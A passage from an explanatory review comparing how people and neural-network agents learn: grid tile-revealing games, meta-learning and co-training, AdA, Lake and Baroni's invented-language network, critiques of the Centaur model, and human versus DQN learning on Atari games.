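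The researchers also compared the agent's next click on partly finished copy, symmetry, connected and pyramid boards with those of ten people per rule. On the symmetry board, the agent tended to click a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people clicked one that had to be red. On the copy board, half the people clicked a tile that the rule guaranteed to be red, and the agent clicked nowhere near the second copy. These examples illustrate the difference, but they come from the four rules on which the agent had the most trouble, and the ten people for each rule had just finished a full set of boards with that rule.

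Three other architectures trained for eight million rounds each. One was a transformer, the design behind most large language models. Another, the Episodic Planning Network, added a memory of recent moves to the recurrent agent. The third, CoRelNet, compares every pair of tiles for similarity. All three did better on metamers on average. The transformer and the Episodic Planning Network both use attention, a mechanism that lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input. Neither favoured rules overall, although the earlier study had suggested that attention might have that effect.

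The exceptions differed between architectures. According to the tables in Kumar and colleagues' preprint, each of the three did better on the rule boards for two rules:

| Architecture | Rules on which it did better than on their metamers |
|---|---|
| Recurrent agent | Rectangle, cross |
| Episodic Planning Network | Connected, pyramid |
| Transformer | Connected, tree |
| CoRelNet | Symmetry, connected |

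Only the copy and zigzag rules do not appear in this table. The variation fits the idea that each architecture has its own meta-inductive bias, though some of it could come from uneven training, since the recurrent agent usually outscored the other three. Either way, there is no single machine bias to compare with a human one.

### An agent trained only on people's boards

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) took the boards in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* from people's expectations, whereas the experimenters in both earlier studies had chosen the rules. They again used Gibbs sampling, but on a 4 by 4 grid and with people replacing the network. Each person saw a board with one tile hidden and chose that tile's colour. The next person received the updated board with another tile hidden. Across 100 chains, 272 people made about 24,000 of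 these choices, and the researchers kept the 500 most frequent boards.

People were asked which colour would make the board follow "a very simple rule", so the boards reflect their ideas of simplicity. They might not apply those ideas to a grid if nobody had mentioned rules, so the boards are not quite samples of what people expect when they see a grid.

A network trained on these boards then generated control boards, as in the earlier studies. The agent practised for a million rounds only on people's boards and was tested on held-out boards of both kinds. It did better on the control boards, whereas people did better on people's boards. Binz and colleagues call the agent's result "quite astonishing", because one would expect an agent to do best on the kind of task it has practised.

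The researchers then tried to give the agent a more human-like bias through *co-training*, which means training a network on a second task alongside the main one. While learning to play, the agent also had to predict a list of numbers that summarised the hidden board. In one version, the numbers encoded human-written descriptions, which often mentioned lines, shapes or letters. In another, they encoded automatic descriptions that only listed the row and column of every red tile.

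Other versions used programs that draw the board with a pen. A system called DreamCoder wrote these programs from basic commands such as "move" and "turn left". With *library learning* switched on, it could also save useful sequences as new commands, much as people say "U shape" instead of describing each stroke.

| What the agent also had to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards |
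| Automatic descriptions | Control boards |
| The colours of all the tiles | No clear difference |
| Programs without library learning | No clear difference |
| Programs with library learning | People's boards |
| People's descriptions | People's boards |

Co-training on people's descriptions improved the agent on people's boards and made it worse on the control boards. A general improvement would have raised both scores, so the descriptions must have changed what the agent looked for. The automatic descriptions identified the same red tiles but did not have this effect, which suggests that the effect came from abstract concepts in people's descriptions, such as lines and shapes.

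### What each group's scores measure

In the two studies on 7 by 7 boards, the difference between scores on rule boards and null boards means different things for people and for agents. The researchers assigned people to boards at random, so both groups arrived with the same expectations on average, and the difference in their scores measures how well those expectations fit each kind of board. Each agent had trained only on the kind of board it was tested on, so the difference in the agents' scores measures how well their architecture learns each kind.

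To match the agents' training, an experiment would have to compare two groups of people who had each practised thousands of boards of one kind. Nobody has made that comparison. People's advantage on rule boards might shrink or reverse after so much practice, and if the learning curves for the two kinds of board cross, performance over 24 boards cannot predict the outcome.

Separate tuning might also have favoured one kind of board. This is not a serious worry for the chains, trees and loops, because the two hyperparameter searches ended with identical settings. But in the eight-rule study, the chosen settings differed between rule boards and their metamers.

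The 4 by 4 study removes the problem of separate training. A single agent with fixed weights played both kinds of board, so its performance gap, like people's, measures how well one set of expectations fits each. In the earlier eight-rule study, Kumar and colleagues had partly addressed the problem by testing some agents trained only on rule boards. For several rules, these agents did at least as well on the metamers as on the rule boards. One agent trained on a mixture of all eight rules, and on no metamers, did so for seven of the eight. Separate training and tuning therefore cannot explain the agents' side of the double dissociation.

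A lack of relevant practice cannot explain it either, because these agents had practised only on rule boards, which should have given them an advantage on those boards. Something about how they learned, or about the metamers themselves, must have outweighed that advantage.

Unlike the agents' side of the result, people's side could be due entirely to prior experience. In the coin example, Ada started with a Beta(1, 1) prior and saw 18 heads and 2 tails. Suppose Dan starts with the same prior but sees 2 heads and 18 tails. If they carry these expectations over to new coins, Ada will do better on coins that favour heads and Dan on coins that favour tails. This is a double dissociation, even though Ada and Dan have the same inductive biases and learn in the same way.

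### What the participants already knew

Adults have seen many rectangles, crosses, staircases and mirror images, and have names for them. Many have probably also played Battleship, where the hidden ships lie in straight lines much like the chains on the grid. A network that starts from random weights has none of this experience.

In the first study, Kumar and colleagues state explicitly that they assume people come to the experiment already able to use abstract structure from prior experience. In the eight-rule study, they assume that people have suitable biases, "innate or learned from prior experience", and give people's rich knowledge of concepts such as rectangles as one possible reason for the result. Under this assumption, leaving people untrained is reasonable. But the study then compares adults with a lifetime of experience to agents with a few million rounds of training, so it cannot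 show that people would learn rules more readily than agents if both had started from nothing.

The instructions in the eight-rule study also told people that they would click on tiles to reveal two-dimensional patterns. This hint is useful on a pyramid board, but on a metamer board it may have led people to look for a regular shape that was not there. Both effects would widen the gap between people's scores on the two kinds of board. The agents received no such hint, although they could have discovered the patterns in training.

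The hint probably does not explain everything. In the first study, people improved more over 24 rule boards than over 24 null boards, so they learned something during the game beyond what they already knew. But either an inborn preference for rules or long experience with regular shapes could explain why they improved faster.

### Differences between the boards

The metamers match the rule boards only in simple statistics, and for two of the eight rules, pyramid and symmetry, even some of these differed significantly. The tests that showed no significant difference may have lacked the power to detect one. In the 4 by 4 study, Kumar and colleagues report that people's boards had 8.4 red tiles on average and the control boards 7.4, and they treat this as a match because p was 0.12. Given the reported spreads, a standard comparison of means would produce that p-value with about two dozen boards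 of each kind. With a thousand of each, the same difference of one tile in 16 would be clearly significant.

Even if metamer boards matched the rule-based boards perfectly on these counts, the two could still differ in more complicated statistics. Metamers are partly meant to allow this, since a rule has to affect some statistic of the boards. Symmetry, for example, makes the colours of distant tiles agree, which counts of neighbours do not capture. The contrast between rules and statistics is therefore not sharp. A sceptic could say that, in the same results, people use regularities spanning the whole board and agents use local ones. The learners would still rely on different things, but people would not need to represent an explicit rule.

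A more serious concern is that a neural network made the metamers. It had learned to fill in one missing tile on a finished rule board, but Gibbs sampling starts from random grids unlike anything in its training, so the resulting boards depend on how the network generalises. If the agents generalise in similar ways, the metamers may be easier for them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have given the metamers statistics that agents learn more easily than people do. In that case, the agents' scores would still be evidence of a bias that networks share, but the metamers would not be a neutral control.

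The studies also lack a score for an ideal player, who knows how often each board occurs and always makes the best possible click. In the 3 by 3 game, such a player averages 0.5 blue tiles on rule boards and 1.33 on null boards, so people who do better on the rule boards may just be playing both kinds well. If the best possible score were instead better on the real metamers than on the rule boards, it would be normal to do better on the metamers, as the agents do, and people's results would need explaining.

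Scoring players against the neighbour heuristic does not solve this problem, because in the 3 by 3 game the heuristic has the same average score on both kinds of board, while the ideal player does not. Binz and colleagues argue that meta-learning can in principle produce something close to an ideal player, but these agents lost to untrained people on many of the rule boards, so they were not ideal there. Researchers could calculate the ideal score for the 4 by 4 boards, because a game in progress has at most 43 million possible states.

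The double dissociation rules out two simple explanations. Rule boards cannot be harder for every kind of player, because people found them easier. And at least in the comparison with the convolutional agent, neither side can be better at the game in general, because each did better than the other on one kind of board.

### How much depends on architecture

The agents' results support the claim that these networks tend to learn something other than the rule when they are trained on reward alone. This conclusion does not depend on how much practice people had, because it comes from agents that trained on one kind of board and did better on another. But it would not follow if the metamers were easier for every player who ignores the rule.

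The co-training results limit how much of this tendency we can attribute to the architecture. The recurrent agent preferred control boards after ordinary training, but preferred people's boards when it was also trained to predict people's descriptions. The same kind of network could therefore acquire the more human-like preference, which supports Kumar and colleagues' claim that meta-learning can produce such biases.

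The descriptions also gave the agents some human experience. People wrote them using concepts they had learned before the study, and a language model pretrained on a lot of text converted the descriptions into numbers. Part of the original gap between people and agents may therefore have come from experience the agents lacked. The programs with library learning produced a similar change without any human descriptions, but the boards that the programs drew still came from people, and DreamCoder had a built-in preference for short programs.

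The agents also trained on a narrow set of boards. Only 500 of the 4 by 4 boards had descriptions, so in a million rounds a co-trained agent saw each training board at least 2,000 times on average. Repeating so few boards puts less pressure on an agent to learn a general rule than training on new shapes would. The number of rounds therefore overstates how varied the agents' experience was.

### Newer models and related tasks

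All the agents in the three studies learned the game from scratch, so the results may not carry over to current AI models. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks that start with random weights. Thomas Griffiths also co-authored all three grid studies.

*Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related experiment in which people and GPT-4 worked with the same kind of 7 by 7 grids, and neither trained on the task. The 348 people played a version of telephone, in which each person saw a board for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory for the next. Over several steps, the boards drift towards patterns people expect. In a second version, players took turns describing a board in words and drawing one from the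 previous player's description.

Boards became simpler when they were passed on through words, for both people and GPT-4, but the effect was larger for people. Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-4 relies on language-like representations even when it works only with images. Neither people nor GPT-4 had practiced, so this comparison is more even than those in the tile-revealing studies, but the tasks still differed. People had to remember the board, while GPT-4 received an image of it and wrote it out as a grid of numbers. Some of GPT-4's changes may have been mistakes in reading the image.

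Later studies have compared people and language models on tasks with similar aims. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (2025) uses a cooperative form of Battleship on an 8 by 8 grid, in which one player can either uncover a tile or ask a question of a partner who sees the whole board. It tests how well players gather information through questions as well as clicks, while the tile-revealing game allows only clicks. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) uses a task in which learners infer the meaning of a made-up word from sets of objects. Human learning curves and error patterns are available for that task, so researchers can test whether a model learns a rule the way people do, as well as whether it succeeds.

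Newer evidence also suggests that the choice of training tasks can make a network's biases more human-like. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) reports that meta-learning on varied tasks about the meaning of images produced visual features that fit human judgements better. Training on the same tasks was less effective when the network did not have to work out each new task from examples. The tasks also had to concern high-level properties of the images rather than textures or parts of objects.

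## Agents trained until they behave like people

Unequal training can make people and agents seem different when they learn in similar ways, or alike when they learn differently. Ada and Ben, for example, reached identical predictions about a coin from different priors. Developers can produce a match like this on purpose by training a system until it behaves like people.

A match between a trained agent and people may support three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. One success is enough to show that a certain type of system can learn the behaviour. To show that the system predicts people, researchers have to test it on people whose data were not used in its training, and preferably on new tasks too. Showing that people acquired the behaviour in the same way also requires evidence about how it develops in people.

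### Human speed after centuries of practice

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team describes AdA, an agent that had no human behaviour to copy. AdA plays in a simulated 3D world of walls, ledges and coloured objects. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules that may be hidden. In one task, AdA has to make the black cube by bringing the right pair of objects together, and a wrong pairing destroys the ingredients. The world resets after each trial of 10 to 40 seconds, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can experiment in one trial and use what it found in the next.

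The team trained AdA by meta-learning on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Training took 100 billion steps. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had itself trained for 25 billion steps. AdA receives 7.5 observations per second of play, so if each step is one observation, its own 100 billion steps amount to about 420 years of continuous play.

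Each of the 100 human players also prepared for the test by completing 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty, which introduced the controls, the screen and the rules of the world. They then attempted 30 tasks that the team had written by hand and kept out of AdA's training. Because people cannot erase their memory of a task, each player got only one attempt at each task, made up of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. The order of the tasks varied between players so that the effects of learning from earlier tasks would average out.

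Both AdA and the human players scored higher on the last trial when they had more trials. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few trials. "Human-timescale adaptation" refers to this improvement over the trials on the new task, where eight trials of 40 seconds take little more than five minutes. It excludes AdA's centuries of practice, the players' 23 practice tasks, and the years that people have spent handling real objects.

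Two details make the comparison of scores less certain. The team chose AdA's hyperparameters by its performance on the hand-written tasks, although the team reports doing little tuning. Players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for this, the team also plotted each group's results relative to its own best score. This makes the rates of improvement easier to compare but removes any information about which group played better.

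The experiment supports the conclusion that an agent can learn to adapt this quickly, but its architecture and training tasks matter. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in this world, and AdA's training worked much better with tasks automatically selected at the edge of the agent's ability than with tasks drawn at random.

There is less reason to think that AdA predicts people, because the team compared typical scores, not individual decisions. AdA also failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. It solved some tasks that people could not, probably because they demanded precise control. The team draws an analogy between its selection of tasks and the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a child is just about ready to learn, but the experiment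 did not test whether people acquired their ability in a similar way.

### Invented words and built-in mistakes

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because they lack *systematicity*, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. A child who learns "skip" can also understand "skip backwards". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni tested people and a network on an invented language designed to measure this ability.

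In the language, some words stand for coloured circles: "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Others work like functions. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Blicket" alternates two colours, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

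Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. Participants practised using the response screen and passed a quiz on the task directions. They then studied examples in four stages, reproducing hidden answers and receiving corrections. By the end they had seen 14 examples, including two showing each function on its own. The test had 10 new instructions, without feedback but with the examples still on the screen. The experiment took 23 minutes on average.

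The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it for 50 passes through 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word that meant red in one episode could mean blue or "repeat twice" in another, so the network could succeed only by inferring meanings from the examples in its input. The language that people learned did not appear in training, and the network's weights stayed fixed during the test.

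Lake and Baroni also built human mistakes into the training. People had answered 80.7% of the test instructions correctly, so the researchers gave the network the correct answer as its target in 80% of cases and a faulty one in the other 20%. The faulty answers imitated two kinds of mistake that people had made. Half translated every word into a single circle, as if there were no functions. The other half applied the rules, but with a chance of swapping the words on either side of a function.

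| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| One circle per word, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Circles left in the order of the words, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The researchers had set the network's error rate to match people's, so the close match in overall accuracy is not evidence of a shared bias. When the network always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling from its possible answers, the best of ten training runs got everything right. The mix of errors matches less well. More than half of the network's errors used one circle per word, which is close to the proportion in its training and more than twice the proportion in people's errors.

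A comparison with other models shows how much the built-in mistakes contributed. Lake and Baroni scored each model by its log-likelihood, which measures the probability the model assigned to people's actual answers. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Log-likelihood of people's answers |
|---|---|
| Network, human mistakes in training | -358.1 |
| Network, only correct answers in training | -496.9 |
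| Hand-written program with the correct rules and human mistakes | -357.2 |
| Hand-written program with the correct rules and random slips | -538.8 |

Adding the mistakes improved both the network and the hand-written program, which then predicted people's behavior about equally well. The network's success at predicting behavior on this task therefore depends heavily on information about human errors that the researchers supplied.

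The network did, however, learn a new language from 14 examples without the researchers supplying the answers for that language. When they trained the same type of network on those 14 examples alone, it failed on every test instruction in all ten runs, so the ability came from training on many grammars. This is good evidence that an ordinary network can learn to generalise systematically.

A second experiment provides better evidence that the network can predict people's answers. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Most followed three preferences: one circle per word, circles in the same order as the words, and a different answer for every instruction. This time, Lake and Baroni trained the network directly on people's answers. It then predicted the answers of participants left out of the training better than a program with the three preferences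 written in. The network's log-likelihood was -693.1, compared with -1,008.5 for the program. But those participants were answering the same seven instructions, so the result does not show that the network would predict people's answers on another task.

The network did not reproduce finer details of human biases that were missing from its training. The same training method also failed completely on parts of two machine-learning benchmarks that required longer outputs or new sentence structures. The network generalised systematically to new languages similar to those it had practised on, but not to every new way of combining words.

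Lake and Baroni say they are modelling adults' skills, not how adults acquire them. They call their training procedure developmentally implausible, since children do not practise on thousands of invented grammars. But they see some merit in the general idea, because children also get better at learning and combining words as they grow up. In their earlier article on meta-learning, Binz and colleagues distinguish between using meta-learning to study how people improve their learning abilities over time and using it as a tool to build learners with chosen properties. Lake and Baroni used it as a tool, and testing the developmental idea would require data from children.

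### Choosing a prior for the network

In *prior distillation*, the method behind McCoy and Griffiths' language-learning network, researchers choose a bias in advance and instil it in a network through the training tasks. If the network then learns like people, that bias and the network's architecture are together enough to produce the behaviour. The result does not show that the bias is necessary or where people got theirs.

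The match can also be less informative than it looks. If researchers choose a prior because it already explains human behaviour in a Bayesian model, a network that has learned the prior should explain the same behaviour. They learn from the network that a neural system can implement the prior and, perhaps, combine it with skills the Bayesian model lacks. To learn something new about people, they need a prediction that did not influence the choice of prior.

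*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports that, after meta-learning on a family of tasks, a network could combine what it had learned about colours and animals in ways the examples had not included. Like people, it also did better when similar examples came in blocks than when they were mixed together. Provided that the training tasks did not themselves favour blocked examples, this benefit is a side effect of training and is more informative than an error rate that researchers copied from people. Even so, people and networks could benefit from blocks for different reasons.

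### Ten million human choices

Centaur goes much further in using human behaviour as training material. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had pretrained on a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on more specific data. Here the data was Psych-101, a set of 160 psychological experiments rewritten as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Fine-tuning left Llama's own weights unchanged and adjusted only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the predictions of people's choices counted in training, so Centaur was not trained to predict the text of the instructions.

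To test Centaur, the researchers set aside 10% of the participants in each experiment. They also used experiments that were not in Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar decision task with magic carpets. Another offered three options, while the closest experiment in the training data offered two. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training. The scores are negative log-likelihoods per choice, so lower is better.

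| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, while 0.58 means 56%. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments used to compare them. This is strong evidence that it predicts the choices of new people in familiar experiments, and the carpet and three-option results extend that to close variations of those experiments. The logic result is less impressive. The questions came from a law-school admission test that usually offers five answers, and if the experiment did too, giving every answer the same probability would score 1.61. Centaur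 improved on Llama but would still have done slightly worse than that.

The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for all participants, because they wanted to predict the choices of new participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers typically fit such models to each participant separately and then test them on that person's other choices. Centaur could adjust to each participant because its prompt included that person's earlier choices.

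### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

Centaur usually predicts one choice at a time, using the person's real history. Suppose someone presses the left button 53 times, notices that the better option has changed, and then presses the right button 47 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will get 98 of the last 99 choices right, but it will never switch if it plays the game itself.

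Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In a game whose better option changed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it chose the same option throughout. Llama predicted the next choice less accurately but adapted in a more human-like way. For this game the researchers compared the models with choices simulated by a standard learning model, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. They had human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training and requires participants to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur kept following the old rule, or abandoned the correct one, considerably more often than people did.

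Binz and colleagues had also run simulations, with better results. In the "horizon task", where players choose between two options with uncertain rewards, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people 52.8. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task to test whether Centaur, like people, explores more when it has six choices left than when it has one. People do this because they can use what they find out in later choices. Centaur did not show this effect when it played alone. The two findings are compatible, because a system can earn about as many points as people without changing its choices for the reason they do. The missing effect matters more than the similar score to someone who wants to use Centaur in place of human participants.

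Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur relies on its instructions, using the four tasks on which it predicted people best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they left only the list of choices, it still beat them on two. People's choices contain patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, which a model can use without information about the task. Centaur predicted people better with the full text, so it was also using the context.

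In a third version, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur did not follow the order consistently and again predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. A person given that order would presumably obey it, so the test is a fair objection to using Centaur as a simulated participant. It is a weaker objection to using Centaur as a predictor, because the people in the data never received the order, and a record of someone choosing "I" is a good reason to ignore the order when predicting their next choice.

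### Prediction and explanation

Other critics accept much of Centaur's predictive success but doubt that it explains anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour without cognition. Established theories of the mind rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur's method could fit such results just as easily if trained on them. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%. That shows what Centaur learned from human data, but it does not answer the objection that the same method could have learned something else.

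Orr and colleagues also object that people and Centaur did different experiments. People saw pictures and had to respond to timed events, while Centaur read a text version that nobody has given to people. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, in their tests its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

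The evidence on reaction times and Binz and colleagues' own evidence concern different measures, although they appear to conflict. People usually respond more slowly when they are less certain. Binz and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted response times from Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, and found that it predicted them better than Llama's uncertainty did. Centaur's uncertainty therefore helps predict how long people take, even if Centaur's own timing is nothing like theirs.

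The most direct evidence for a similarity beyond behaviour comes from brain scans. Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people doing a decision task better than Llama's did, although Centaur's training included no brain data. For people reading sentences, the improvement was tiny and reached statistical significance only when the researchers pooled all the model's layers. The scans suggest that fine-tuning made some of the information inside the model more useful for predicting human brain activity. They do not show that the model and the brain process that information in the same way, let alone that they learned to do so in the same way. Centaur learned from millions of other people's choices, which the participants had no access to.

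When the paper came out, Marcel Binz conceded much of the objection about explanation, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. The paper describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step.

Binz and colleagues also give an example of how Centaur might help. In an existing experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of varying reliability. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of how participants decided. According to this description, participants picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a simple model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple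 model did not. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised model that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, and researchers can see its assumptions about people directly.

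## How fast people and agents learn video games

Video games are convenient for studying sample efficiency because a computer can record every frame of practice and every point scored. In the comparison that many later studies build on, an agent matched a person on many of the games after practising each one for about 924 hours, while the person practised each for about two.

### One tester and 49 Atari games

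Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called a deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. The network uses the last few frames to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring, with later points counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, then adjusts its weights if the points that follow don't match. The researchers trained a new network for each game but kept the architecture and hyperparameters the same.

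The comparison used one professional games tester as the human player. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose this person or which games the tester already knew. The tester practised each game for around two hours, then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound, pausing or saving. The human score for each game was the average score over those rounds.

Because some games award far more points than others, the researchers normalised the scores:

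normalised score = 100 × (agent − random player) / (tester − random player)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. In the game Frostbite, random play earns about 65 points and the tester averaged 4,335, so 2,200 points would count as 50%. Mnih and colleagues treated 75% or more as human-level, and DQN reached that on 29 of the 49 games.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to play many games well from the screen and the score, but weak evidence about people in general. One tester's average doesn't show how much players differ or whether that tester was still improving after two hours.

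### Learning Frostbite in minutes

Frostbite was one of DQN's worst games. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* reports that DQN scored less than 10% as much as the human tester after 924 hours of play. A later version that made better use of its stored experience reached 83%, but it had under 3.5% after two hours, 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. These percentages compare raw scores, and random play gets about 1.5%.

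Two of the paper's authors then tried Frostbite after watching two minutes of expert play. They scored 3,520 and 4,060 after about five minutes of practice, and 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes. These scores suggest that people can reach the tester's level in much less than two hours. They don't prove that either author had become a better player than the tester, because each score comes from a single round, while the tester's 4,335 is an average.

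Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, collected learning curves online from 127 people. Each person spent at least 15 minutes on one of four games, which they had not played before. The researchers chose two games on which people beat an improved DQN and two on which the DQN beat people. On all four, people did better than random play within the first minute, and within a few minutes they passed the score the DQN reached after 115 hours. On three of the four, they reached the tester's level within the 15 minutes.

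The curves somewhat overstate people's performance, because each point is the highest score a person had achieved so far. A curve can therefore never fall, and a single lucky round can lift it above the tester's average. This could make people appear to match the tester sooner than they did, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between minutes and 115 hours.

Tsividis and colleagues give a different reason for calling the comparison with the agent's early scores unfair. People start with a working visual system, while the agent has to learn to see. So they also compared how fast people and the agent improved from the same score. This allows for the agent's slow start, but a person and an agent with the same score may still know very different things about the game.

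Further groups of 63 to 72 people played Frostbite under changed conditions. The average first-round score was 356 under normal conditions, 1,144 after watching a video of another player, and 1,848 after reading the game's manual. A few minutes of reading therefore helped people more than hours of play helped the agent, but only because the people could already read and understood what the manual described.

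Blurring the birds, fish and other animals made no significant difference, with an average score of 417. Tsividis and colleagues had expected this, since they believe people learn quickly mainly because of general expectations about objects, and that knowledge of particular things such as birds matters little. But the water, floes and igloo remained recognisable, and scores varied so much that the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

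### Redrawing a game to remove prior knowledge

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports a more thorough test. The researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game so that players could not rely on particular kinds of knowledge. A different group of 120 people played each version once, without being told the goal.

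| Change to the game | Knowledge that no longer helps | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | How to use a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | Where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Spikes look like ice cream, the door like an enemy, and so on | What each object is (now misleading) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
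| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | Where one can walk, and that similar things behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | What each object is, and that distinct objects are worth exploring | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual knowledge above is hidden | All of it | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

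The layout, the rules and the shortest route stayed the same in all the redrawn versions, so a player with no expectations about pictures should need about the same time for each. The extra time people need is an estimate of how much time their knowledge normally saves them. By this estimate, being able to interpret the screen makes people about 11 times faster.

People's choices also changed as this explanation predicts. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

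The redrawn games could also be harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent that gets extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Hiding what the objects were, which things were objects, or where one could walk did not significantly change how long the agent took. But the agent needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional layers, which process a pattern the same way wherever it appears and so give the agent a prior of its own, an expectation of similarity.

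This check is useful but limited, because the full game was too hard for any available agent, so the agent played a smaller one. The results also include only five successful runs, too few to rule out a moderate slowdown.

The 20-minute figure is also uncertain. Many people gave up on the hardest version, and if the slowest players were the most likely to quit, the true average is higher. The different kinds of knowledge also seem to overlap, so that people can apparently fall back on one kind when another is missing. Hiding each of the four kinds of visual knowledge separately caused delays that add up to 11.7 minutes, but hiding all four at once delayed people by about 18 minutes.

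Even without this knowledge, people needed far fewer actions than the agent. In a simple trial game, they made about 3,000 key inputs a minute, so 20 minutes at that rate would be roughly 60,000. The agent needed about 4 million to finish that game. The remaining gap might come from people having a better way of learning, but they also still knew other things, such as that games have goals and that progress often means moving up or to the right.

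Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

Dubey and colleagues note that people relied most on the knowledge that infants acquire earliest. Two-month-olds already have a primitive notion of an object, but children don't quickly recognize particular objects until 18 to 24 months. There may be a link, but with so few kinds of knowledge to compare, the match could be a coincidence.

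### Agents that start with knowledge

The opposite experiment is to give an agent some of this knowledge and see whether it learns as fast as people. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues did this with an agent called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see. It assumes that objects of the same kind behave alike, that objects affect each other only on contact, and that a player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

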